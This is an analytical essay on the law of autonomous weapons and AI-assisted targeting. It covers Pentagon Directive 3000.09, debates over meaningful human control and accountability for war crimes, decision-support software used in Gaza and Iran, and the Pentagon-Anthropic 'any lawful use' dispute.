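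Human Rights Watch criticized the lack of new limits. In a review written with Harvard Law School's International Human Rights Clinic, it objected that the directive still prohibits no autonomous weapon, allows waivers, and does not define an "appropriate level" of judgment or state who determines it. In 2019 a Pentagon spokesperson reportedly said that no weapon had yet been required to undergo the senior review. When campaigners asked again in 2023, an official would not comment on individual weapons. This secrecy is a serious weakness in a flexible standard. Courts clarify a word like "reasonable" by publishing their decisions, but outsiders cannot learn what the Pentagon considers "appropriate" if it publishes none.

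Some of the review's complaints about wording are weaker. It criticises the Pentagon for deleting the word "control" in several places, but its main example is a phrase about unauthorised people taking control of a weapon, which has little to do with a commander's control. The official explained that the word had raised questions about how control differed from judgment.

The new definition of an "unintended engagement" matters more, because the directive's tests are meant to prevent such engagements. The old definition covered force that damaged people or objects the operators had not intended to target. The new one covers force against people or objects that commanders or operators did not intend to target. Human Rights Watch fears that tests will now overlook civilian harm around a correctly chosen target, while the official said the aim was to broaden the definition. Both are partly right,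 because the new wording includes a shot at the wrong target that does no damage, but seems to leave out damage to a house beside the right target. Proportionality still applies to that damage, but a test for unintended engagements might not count it.

Human Rights Watch proposes three rules of its own:

- a ban on weapons that by their nature select and engage targets without meaningful human control;
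- a ban on autonomous weapons that target people;
- a requirement of meaningful human control over all other autonomous weapons.

The ban on targeting people is the easiest to apply because it doesn't require anyone to measure control. The other two rules depend on the disputed meaning of "meaningful". The ban would also prevent the uses that Horowitz finds hardest to validate. Its drawback is that it would still apply if a weapon proved better than soldiers at sparing civilians.

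### A looser definition of control

DiNapoli, a US Army lawyer, wants the Pentagon to adopt a less demanding form of meaningful human control. He considers control generally meaningful if a person can understand a system and shape its outcomes. People can exercise it by designing and testing the system, operating it or supervising it, and less involvement in one role requires more in another. He compares this to a father walking with two four-year-olds. The father's own child has learned to stop at the road when told, but he may have to grab the neighbour's child by the hand.

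Under this definition, people can control an air-defence gun even in its fully autonomous mode, because engineers programmed and tested its rules for recognising threats. DiNapoli concludes that the United States already follows something close to meaningful human control and could influence the term's meaning by accepting it.

The directive's own history gives this some support. DiNapoli compares four earlier definitions of meaningful human control, and only one does not require an ability to intervene. That one requires informed decisions, enough information to ensure that an attack is lawful, well-tested weapons and trained operators. Horowitz and Scharre wrote it in 2015 for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. Scharre had led the working group that drafted the 2012 directive (introduction to Scharre 2023, in *DoD Autonomous Weapons Policy*). People behind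 both versions of the directive had therefore proposed a definition of control that the directive could largely satisfy.

But the other three definitions require an ability to intervene, so their supporters may not accept DiNapoli's version. The ICRC, which wrote one of them, has questioned whether control during development and deployment can make up for little or no control during the attack. If it can, almost any well-tested weapon might count as under human control, and replacing "judgment" with "control" would change little.

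DiNapoli's requirement of understanding is more useful, and it bears directly on Dunlap's question about learning systems. He argues that an analyst who writes careful prompts for an AI platform has only an illusion of control if the developers do not understand how it produces its output. But he accepts that understanding can come from extensive testing, just as Kepler understood the motion of the planets before Newton explained it. Dunlap's scenario tests could provide such understanding, at least for a weapon that stops learning before deployment.

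DiNapoli answers the objection that machines are too fast for people to control by saying that a conductor does not have to play every instrument. He also thinks people may show more restraint than the law requires. In his example, an autonomous drone follows enemy fighters from a crowded street into a quieter one, then fires and kills several civilians. The fighters would have reached an empty clearing a block later. He treats the strike as lawful but suggests that a human might have waited. The example is not entirely convincing, because the duty to take feasible precautions might require the drone to wait, and programmers could instruct it to do so.

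### Malekos Smith on the UN talks

In December 2018 Lawfire published *Who's Driving This Train?*, a guest post by Zhanna Malekos Smith, a former Air Force lawyer who was then a scholar at Duke Law School. She criticises a view in the chair's report on that August's UN talks that "no further legal measures were needed" because international humanitarian law fully applies to autonomous weapons. She thinks important legal questions are still open.

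She begins with "intelligent autonomy". An automatic system follows a preset path and corrects small deviations. Autonomy is a spectrum that can extend to machines that learn and evolve without human design input. The UN report called for more study of autonomy in targeting, so she finds it contradictory to declare the legal work finished. She compares this to a train conductor who urges passengers to board but won't let anyone on or off.

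She lists unresolved questions about attacks by non-state groups, state responsibility, reciprocity, decisions to resort to force, and self-defence when a state cannot quickly tell who attacked it. She discusses only reciprocity at length. Soldiers have more reason to obey the rules of war if their enemies do too, and she asks how a control algorithm could include that idea. She also contrasts Human Rights Watch's argument that machines lack the human qualities needed to follow the law with the legal scholar Michael Schmitt's account of how much modern sensors can detect. She wants the 2019 UN talks to examine how the law applies in all five areas. She does not propose a ban, a treaty text or a minimum level of human control.

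Her post does not mention Dunlap, but she attacks a view close to his. They disagree less than it seems, though, because he also wanted testing norms and was open to adjusting state responsibility, and clarifying how existing law applies does not necessarily require new law.

Her charge of contradiction is weak, because a government can study a technology further and still believe existing law is enough. Her example of reciprocity is not persuasive either, because governments decide how to respond when an enemy breaks the rules, and they can change a weapon's instructions without programming reciprocity into it. State responsibility and self-defence are better examples, since the law may be clear in general but hard to apply when nobody can explain or trace an attack.

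### Bianchi on certification and audits

Angelina Bianchi, then a Duke law student, made a much more detailed proposal in *Regulating the Third Frontier*, an August 2021 essay for the center's series. She thanks Dunlap for his "support and guidance", and the Lawfire post of the same title that introduced the essay calls it "innovative". Bianchi (2021) argues that autonomous weapons are probably inevitable and a ban is implausible, but that existing law does not deal with all their risks. Like Dunlap, she is mainly concerned with weapons that use machine learning.

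Bianchi argues that meaningful human control is possible without a person at the end of the "kill chain", the sequence of steps that leads to an attack, because a commander still decides when and where to use the weapon. The law does not necessarily require the weapon to assess proportionality itself. That would be difficult, because a target's military value can change after launch and the weapon would need constant updates. Instead, the commander can consider how reliably the weapon identifies targets and decide whether to use it at all.

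She then explains why this is not enough. Commanders may trust the machine more than their own judgment, and a learning weapon may change after its review. The weapon may also achieve its military objective in a way that damages wider political goals. Developers may not notice that it has learned the wrong lesson, as happened with a commercial hiring tool that learned to use applicants' gender. A commander may also do everything properly and still not prevent an unlawful result, in which case nobody may be liable.

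Her solution has several parts:

- A new agency, or a dedicated Pentagon division, would make private developers involve experts in the law of war and government policy from the design stage.
- It would certify each weapon before use, after rigorous tests showing that it performs better than humans in similar circumstances and has protection against cyberattacks.
- Periodic audits would check whether a weapon that keeps learning still meets the standard, and whether people can understand its decisions.
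- States would be strictly liable for harm their weapons cause. Commanders who made a proper proportionality assessment would not be, unless they used a weapon that had not passed certification or was overdue for an audit.

Bianchi agrees with Dunlap on much of the underlying law. She cites his 2016 article for the view that commanders need a reasonable understanding of the weapon, and that a weapon can be lawful even if nobody would be civilly liable for the harm it causes. But she wants a new regulator and strict liability, while he would rely mainly on existing law and testing norms. Her certification would also require a weapon to follow the law better than a human system does, whereas Dunlap would accept equal compliance.

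Her audits are a practical way to check weapons that change after approval, but the weapons can still change between audits. She admits that it would be impossible to know that every version of every algorithm was compliant and explainable. This also weakens her claim about control. If a commander cannot predict how a weapon has changed since its last audit, the decision to deploy it may not give the commander much control over what it attacks. Crootof's idea of prohibiting learning in the field would prevent much of this problem, but Bianchi expects these weapons to improve through field experience.

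## Who answers when AI helps choose a target

In 2015 Human Rights Watch argued that when a fully autonomous weapon kills unlawfully, there will often be nobody to punish. Dunlap replied in a 2016 law journal article, which his April 2018 Lawfire post draws on. Both were writing about machines that attack by themselves. Armies now also use software that proposes targets for a person to approve. That person clearly makes the decision, but may know very little about the target.

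### The accountability gap

Human Rights Watch's *Mind the Gap* (2015), written with Harvard Law School's International Human Rights Clinic, considers each possible defendant. An autonomous weapon cannot form an intention or be deterred by punishment, and international courts try only natural persons. A commander who deliberately used one to murder civilians would be guilty, but Human Rights Watch expects such cases to be rare. Programmers and manufacturers will usually have neither intended nor foreseen the killing.

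Command responsibility makes superiors liable if they knew or should have known of a subordinate's crime and failed to prevent or punish it. Human Rights Watch thinks the doctrine does not work for autonomous weapons, because a machine has no mental state and so cannot commit the underlying crime. Even if a court ignored that problem, the commander might not know enough about the technology to foresee the attack, or might have lost contact with the weapon.

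Civil lawsuits face other obstacles. In the United States, the military is immune from suits over its policy decisions, its combat activities and its acts abroad. Contractors are also immune if they follow government specifications and do not deliberately mislead the military. Even without these immunities, victims would need costly experts to prove a defect in complex software. A no-fault scheme could compensate them, but it would not punish anyone, so Human Rights Watch concludes that states should ban the weapons.

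### Dunlap's reply

Human Rights Watch wrote that neither criminal nor civil law "guarantees adequate accountability". Dunlap replied in *Accountability and Autonomous Weapons* (2016) that no one can guarantee accountability, but that the law provides enough tools to impose it when appropriate. Autonomous weapons are not exempt from the rules that apply to other weapons.

His 2018 post, *Autonomous weapons and the law*, adds that a weapon can pass an Article 36 review even if prosecutors could not hold anyone criminally accountable for what it does. This is correct, because no rule prohibits a weapon simply because its users would be hard to convict. Human Rights Watch relies on states' duties to prosecute grave breaches and give victims a remedy, but a state can fail in those duties while using a lawful weapon. But Human Rights Watch was asking for a new treaty, and a weapon's current legality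 does not show that it should remain legal.

Dunlap also proposes a rule of responsibility under which anyone who activates an autonomous weapon must understand it reasonably well and have good grounds to expect it to operate lawfully in the circumstances. Command responsibility requires a subordinate to have committed a crime, but this rule avoids that problem by treating the machine as a weapon and the person who activates it as the attacker.

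The rule leaves nobody guilty when a careful commander activates a well-tested weapon and it does something nobody expected, because the commander has met Dunlap's standard. Crootof (2016), in *War torts*, accepts that result. She writes that no one "can--or should--be held criminally liable" unless someone acted intentionally or recklessly, so she wants states to be liable instead.

### Is unreasonable conduct a war crime?

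Jens David Ohlin, a law professor at Cornell, thinks commanders can and should be responsible for war crimes they commit through autonomous weapons. But he expects many cases to depend on recklessness, which he says has been hard to prosecute coherently under international criminal law. Recklessness means knowing there is a serious risk of hitting civilians and attacking anyway, whereas negligence means failing to notice a risk that a competent commander would have noticed.

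Dunlap does not dispute Ohlin's reading of the precedents, but answers that people who fail to act "reasonably" might also be accountable. He cites Ian Henderson and Kate Reece, who conclude in an article on proportionality that the law judges an attacker's decision by the standard of a "reasonable military commander". They rely partly on the case of Stanislav Galić, who commanded Bosnian Serb forces around Sarajevo. In his case, the UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia asked whether a reasonably well-informed person in the attacker's circumstances, making reasonable use of the available information, could have expected excessive civilian casualties. Dunlap concludes that a person who uses an autonomous weapon unreasonably and causes such casualties "may be criminally culpable", which might "mitigate if not obviate" Ohlin's concern.

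Unreasonable conduct is not usually enough for a war crime, though. Rona (2026) points out in *The Iranian School Strike* that some violations of the law of war are not crimes. The passage Dunlap quotes from *Galić* concerns whether an attack was disproportionate. To convict someone of launching such an attack, the judges also required that the person acted wilfully and knew the circumstances that made excessive casualties likely. Additional Protocol I has a similar knowledge requirement.

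The judges in *Galić* accepted that recklessness could count as acting wilfully, but they excluded mere negligence. The recklessness standard gives Dunlap a better answer to Ohlin than the reasonable-commander standard does, because under it a court could convict a commander who knew the danger and ignored it. The International Criminal Court may be stricter, since a 2008 decision in its *Katanga* case supports the view that war crimes in the conduct of hostilities require direct intent.

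Dunlap also quotes the tribunal's finding that apparently disproportionate attacks may support an inference that the attacker was really targeting civilians. The inference is a way to prove intent, which is still required. It was easier to draw in *Galić*, which concerned a long campaign of sniping and shelling, than it would be after one unexpected attack by a machine.

National law offers other ways to hold people accountable. The US military can punish negligent dereliction of duty, for instance. Dunlap is right that several such ways exist, but the record of using them is less reassuring. *Blame the Pentagon, Not AI, for Preventable Targeting Mistakes* (Crootof, 2026) cites a 2015 US strike on a medical facility in Afghanistan that killed at least 42 people and a 2021 strike there that killed 10 civilians. The Pentagon disciplined 16 people after the first strike but brought no criminal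 charges, and it punished nobody after the second.

### Heller and Bo on mistakes

Heller uses this existing gap to defend autonomous weapons. A soldier commits no war crime by firing at a civilian vehicle they believe is an enemy tank, or if their normally reliable missile malfunctions. Heller argues that the gap for autonomous weapons matters only if it is larger than the gap for human soldiers, and he expects machines to misidentify fewer targets.

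Marta Bo's 2025 reply to Heller, *Countering the “Humans vs. AWS” Narrative and the Inevitable Accountability Gaps*, accepts that the accountability gap exists but not that it is inevitable. ("AWS" means autonomous weapon systems.) Bo attributes the gap partly to laws that mainly punish intended harm and partly to a lack of political will. Calling something a "mistake" can also hide a series of failures. In an account she quotes from Oona Hathaway and Azmat Khan, the person estimating civilian casualties may feel pressed to give a low figure. The commander trusts that estimate and later blames faulty intelligence, so everyone involved can believe that someone else was responsible.

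Bo also doubts that anyone can make Heller's comparison. Militaries lack good statistics on human targeting errors, and a machine's accuracy on test data may not predict its accuracy in a different war. People and machines contribute to the same errors, because programmers choose the data and categories that shape a machine's output, which then influences the person who approves the attack.

Bo expects prosecutors to rely more on failures to supervise and on risks that users could foresee. This could make the law fairer to victims, but the person nearest the machine might take the blame for decisions made by others. She notes that something similar happened in aviation, where responsibility still centered on pilots as automated systems took over more of the flying.

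Heller's comparison shows that the lack of accountability is not a special reason to ban autonomous weapons if their users make no more unpunished mistakes than soldiers do, but it does not show that the present level of accountability is acceptable. Bo's objection is also stronger for software that advises people, because there is no separate machine whose record anyone could compare with a soldier's.

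### Software that proposes targets

A decision-support system analyses data or proposes targets, but a person decides whether to attack. The Israeli military has used two, Gospel and Lavender, in Gaza. The main American one, Palantir's Maven Smart System, grew out of a Pentagon programme called Project Maven. It lets staff plan strikes in a single program and cuts hours or days of work to minutes, according to Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) reports that senior US officials said the Pentagon relied on it to identify top-priority targets in Iran and help choose the weapons.

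Directive 3000.09 does not generally cover such software. It applies to weapon systems and excludes autonomous systems that are not weapons, and a program that shows a commander a proposed target cannot fire at it. The directive does apply when the same function is part of a semi-autonomous weapon, which may alert its operator to possible targets. Bo adds that developers could modify some of these systems to attack without a person's approval, which would make them autonomous weapons. Software outside these cases is still subject to the Pentagon's AI principles and the law of war, but not to the directive's tests. The directive therefore requires more of a gun that shoots down missiles than of software that helps choose bombing targets.

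In a monograph on lethal autonomous weapons, Deveraux (2026) identifies a gap in Pentagon policy on their use, even for weapons the directive covers. He proposes a framework of certification, authority, restrictions and accountability.

There are conflicting accounts of how Israel used its software. Bo quotes a +972 Magazine report in which a source said people often served as a "rubber stamp" for Lavender and normally spent about 20 seconds on each target, mainly to check that the target was male. The Lieber Institute's *The Gospel, Lavender, and the Law of Armed Conflict* (2024) describes the software's output as a starting point for a human analyst in a complex targeting process.

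Whether the attacks were lawful depends heavily on which account is accurate, even though the software is the same. Perry World House's *Designing Lawful Military AI* similarly presents Gaza as a wider failure to follow the law of war rather than a straightforward failure of weapons review. That fits Dunlap's general focus on how people use a weapon. But Scharf and Bazzy (2026), in *Criminal Accountability for AI Generated War Crimes*, see a danger in including a human decision-maker who is only nominally in charge. They ask whether responsibility then lies with programmers, procurement officers, operators, commanders or their superiors.

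On Lawfire, Dunlap does not appear to have discussed Project Maven or AI targeting in Gaza or Iran. His rule concerns the person who activates an autonomous weapon, so applying it to someone who approves a proposed target goes beyond what he wrote.

### An invented attack

Suppose a commander is looking for enemy command posts in a town. Her software combines drone video, intercepted calls and older maps. It proposes a two-storey house with 90% confidence and estimates that a bomb would kill two civilians. Her staff expect the enemy officers to leave within ten minutes.

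She first needs to know what the 90% means. It could mean that 90 out of every 100 proposals with this score are right. It could also mean that the software recognised 90% of the command posts in its tests, which is much less reassuring. Suppose the software also wrongly flags 1% of other buildings, and the area contains 10 command posts and 2,000 other buildings. It would then flag nine command posts and 20 other buildings, so fewer than a third of its proposals would be right.

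The estimate of civilian deaths may depend on the same uncertainty. Perhaps two civilians would die if the house is a command post, but it might instead be a family home with ten civilians inside. If there really is a 90% chance that it is a command post, and the bomb would kill everyone in a family home, the expected number of civilian deaths is 0.9 × 2 + 0.1 × 10 = 2.8, which is 40% more than the figure on the screen.

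Proportionality under the law of war involves more than this calculation. Attackers must also do everything feasible to verify that a target is military, so the commander cannot resolve her doubts about the house simply by averaging.

In *Applying Precautions in Target Verification with AI Decision Support Systems*, Wolf (2025) divides the use of this software into legal qualification, classification, and identification or location. Here, the commander and her lawyers would decide that command posts are lawful targets. Analysts or software would determine which signs indicate a command post, then match those signs to a particular house. If heavy phone traffic is one of the signs, the software might, with high confidence, identify a phone repair shop as a command post.

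Under Dunlap's rule, the commander would probably have to know how the software performed in similar towns, which buildings it tends to misidentify, how old its data are, and whether anyone has checked the house independently. She would not have to understand the code. If a drone could take a new picture in five minutes, she should probably wait for it.

Now suppose the house was a family home and the bomb killed ten civilians. Her liability would depend on what she knew and did before the attack:

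| Before the attack | Did she act reasonably? | Did she commit a war crime? |
|---|---|---|
| She checked the house with a new picture, which showed nothing unusual | Probably | No |
| She trusted the 90% and did not ask what it meant | Probably not | Probably not, if she was unaware of the danger |
| She knew the maps were years old and that nobody had checked the house | No | Possibly, if the court accepts recklessness |
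| She knew it was a family home | No | Yes |

The hardest case for Dunlap is the second row, where a commander trusts the software completely. She does not notice the risk, so she is negligent rather than reckless. Her over-trust helped cause the deaths, but it also gives her a defence to a war crimes charge. Training could weaken that defence, because a commander who has learned how the software fails can less easily claim that she was unaware of the danger.

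Over-trust could also change what counts as reasonable. If most commanders rely on the software, a court may find it harder to call that reliance unreasonable. Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) warns that civilian protection could gradually weaken as states treat "probabilistic outputs as substitutes for legal assessment."

The Lieber Institute's *Fighting at Machine Speed* also raises the possibility that commanders who fail to understand or use such systems might not be assessing the available information in good faith, though it adds that they do not have to accept every recommendation.

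In *AI-Augmented Targeting and Reining in the Law of the Horse*, Captain Christopher Lin suggests that relying on machine outputs may be unavoidable and examines when it is justifiable. "The law of the horse" is a judge's joking name for the idea that general legal principles can govern new technologies. Lin thinks those principles may be inadequate for AI in targeting, whereas Dunlap prefers to rely on them. The reasonable-commander standard can accommodate the software, but it needs detailed rules about verification and training to restrain commanders who trust the software too much.

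### The school in Minab

*AI-Enabled Targeting and the Structural Strain on International Humanitarian Law* (Woodcock and Dorsey, 2026) reports that a bombing on February 28, 2026, destroyed a school in Minab, Iran, and killed at least 157 people, including 120 schoolchildren. The paper attributes the attack to US forces, but the Pentagon had issued no official statement by mid-July. Klare cites a New York Times report that an ongoing investigation had found the United States responsible.

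Semafor's sources blamed people, not AI. Satellite images showed new walls and a new, separate entrance at the site, and public information showed that it contained a school. But people checking the target against old information could easily have mistaken the whole site for a military one unless they compared new images with earlier ones.

Kumar (2026) argues in *Was the Attack on an Iranian Primary School a War Crime?* that the attack may have been criminal if recklessness led to it, even if nobody meant to hit a school. A reviewer who wrongly believed the target information was current may have been negligent, while one who knew it was out of date and approved the target anyway may have been reckless. The published accounts do not establish which happened, or whether software contributed to the error. Outdated information can cause the same mistake without AI, but software that speeds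 up targeting could leave people less time to catch the mistake.

### The dispute over "any lawful use"

In 2026 the Pentagon and Anthropic disagreed about whether an AI company may restrict how the military uses its products. A Pentagon memorandum had ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" clause into contracts within 180 days, according to a commentary from the University of Oxford. It stated that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment." The clause is incompatible with Anthropic's condition on autonomous weapons, described in the Brennan Center's *The Military's Use of AI, Explained* (2026).

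The Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk while finalising an agreement with OpenAI, a competitor. *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, reports that a federal appeals court upheld the designation in September 2026, although a court in California had found a parallel designation to be unconstitutional retaliation.

In *Testing the Limits*, Shoker and Dorsey (2026) treat the dispute as being about who sets the legal, ethical and safety limits for military AI. A supplier's restriction can prevent a use before anyone dies, without anyone having to prove what a commander was thinking. But it gives a private company a say in how a military fights. An "any lawful use" clause removes the company's limit and leaves more to the law of war, including the uncertain standard for judging commanders who rely on software.

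Dunlap does not appear to have published a view on the dispute over whether a company may restrict its own product. According to *The Power of Principles* (Fixter, 2026), he argued in an October 2026 talk at Carnegie Mellon University that the law should focus less on rules for every new technology and more on broad principles such as human dignity, restraint and the protection of civilians. Someone could accept that argument and still take either side of the dispute.
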